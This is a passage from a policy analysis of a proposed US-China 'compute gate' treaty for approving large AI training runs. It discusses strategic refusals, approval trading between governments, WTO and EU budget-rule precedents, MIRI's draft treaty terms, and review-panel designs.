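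The scenario's writer may be right that bargaining with good information is better than an uncontrolled race. But bargaining would still make a poor gate, because a developer cannot prepare an application if the criteria depend on a phone call between presidents. Officials could also cite a formal rule when a leader wanted to concede on a safety question in return for something else.

Formal rules also have limits, even at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which the critic cites as a better system. Since 1995, a WTO ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the losing country cannot block it. But members appoint appeals judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear cases. States that set up an appeals process for a compute gate could avoid this by agreeing on a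 long list of panelists at the start and drawing each panel from it at random.

### Refusing a safe model to gain time

Governments have used required approvals as bargaining chips before, or at least appeared to. The American chip company Qualcomm needed permission from nine regulators to buy its Dutch rival NXP for about $44 billion. By July 2018 eight had agreed, but China's had not, and Qualcomm abandoned the purchase when its deadline passed. The United States and China were in a trade dispute at the time, though China denied any connection. That December, after Trump and Xi met, the White House said Xi was open to approving the deal if the companies proposed it again.

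Inspectors would have more to gain from delay at a compute gate. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in AI at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if the United States halted. A Chinese inspector who demanded three months of extra tests, and then three more, could remove much of that lead while American developers waited. American inspectors could use the same method to stop a Chinese developer from catching up.

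It would be hard to prove that a refusal was strategic. In the illustrative example, an honest reviewer wrongly refuses one safe model in ten, so a single refusal is weak evidence of strategy. An honest reviewer would wrongly refuse three safe models in a row by chance once in 1,000 times, but with a few applications a year, three refusals might take a year or more to accumulate. The other reviewers would also have to be sure the models were safe.

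It would help if an inspector who refused a model had to name in writing the test, the result and the change that would make the model acceptable. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* tested a stricter rule, in which a veto stood only if an independent test house had measured the disputed cases again. The rule resolved the conflicts in the trials, and the parties had to disclose only between 1 and 13 records. At a gate, if a Chinese inspector reported that an American model had broken into a network in nine attempts out of ten, a third laboratory could repeat the test. But it could not test the claim that a model ten times larger would be dangerous, so an inspector who wanted to cause delay would base the refusal on a forecast. A panel could still ask whether the same inspector had made that forecast about Chinese models with similar results.

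Applying the same ceiling to both countries would give each less reason to delay approval. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, both countries raise the ceiling on AI abilities at the same time and rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote part of the scenario. If a refusal kept the ceiling down for everyone, a country that held back its rival would also hold back its own companies. This works best when both countries have reached the ceiling. If the leading American model had used 10²⁵ FLOP and the leading Chinese one only 3 × 10²⁴, a delay would barely affect China, since its developers could keep training larger models until they reached the existing ceiling.

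Review panels could handle the remaining refusals. A panel might include experts from both countries and several others, and have a fixed time to examine the stated reasons. If the inspector gave no reasons, the refusal could lapse and the reserve panel could vote instead. If the inspector cited a measured danger, the refusal could stand unless the review panel found the measurement wrong. The review panel would sometimes be wrong too, and if a state overrode its rival's sincere objection, the rival might soon leave.

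Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. These terms would discourage a government from leaving over one unfair refusal. They might also encourage a government that faced repeated refusals to stay in the treaty and train in secret.

### Trading approvals

Giving both Washington and Beijing a veto offers little protection if both want to approve. Each might have a company waiting for a larger run, and each might overlook a problem in the other's model in return for the same favour. This could happen without an explicit bargain, because inspectors would soon notice that a strict report on a foreign model brought a strict report on one of their own.

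In the illustrative example, trading approvals has the same effect as misleading evidence. If the two governments traded approvals in 5% of dangerous cases, at least 5% of dangerous cases would pass, however good the inspectors were. Equal treatment could make this worse. Raising the ceiling for both countries on the same day would discourage each from blocking the other, but would also give both a reason to approve.

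European governments did something similar with their budget rules. In November 2003, EU finance ministers had to decide whether to take further action against France and Germany, which had both repeatedly exceeded the limit on budget deficits. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each used its vote to support the other. The ministers put both cases on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, and governments loosened the rules the following year.

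Governments could also trade approvals for concessions outside AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that when the two countries agreed on the channel in September, they also agreed to keep talking about trade and military matters. If the same leaders handled gate decisions alongside tariffs, they could exchange an approval for a tariff cut or another trade concession. This would be harder if separate officials made the gate decisions on separate dates, with the test results published.

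The technical body in MIRI's draft can pause a run that both the United States and China have approved. But the executive council can dismiss the body's head at will, and the council's members pay the body's regular budget and can veto its decisions. While the two countries are the only members, they could overrule or replace anyone who objected to a deal between them.

A third signatory with no training run at stake would be harder to include in the trade, though the two powers could still put pressure on it. Requiring its signature would also cause more false refusals. In the illustrative example, the rate rises from 19% with two required approvals to 27.1% with three. Washington and Beijing might refuse to give another country a permanent veto, but they might accept a reviewer who could delay a run for 60 days and publish the reasons. The two governments could still go ahead after the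 delay, but the reviewer's objection would be public.
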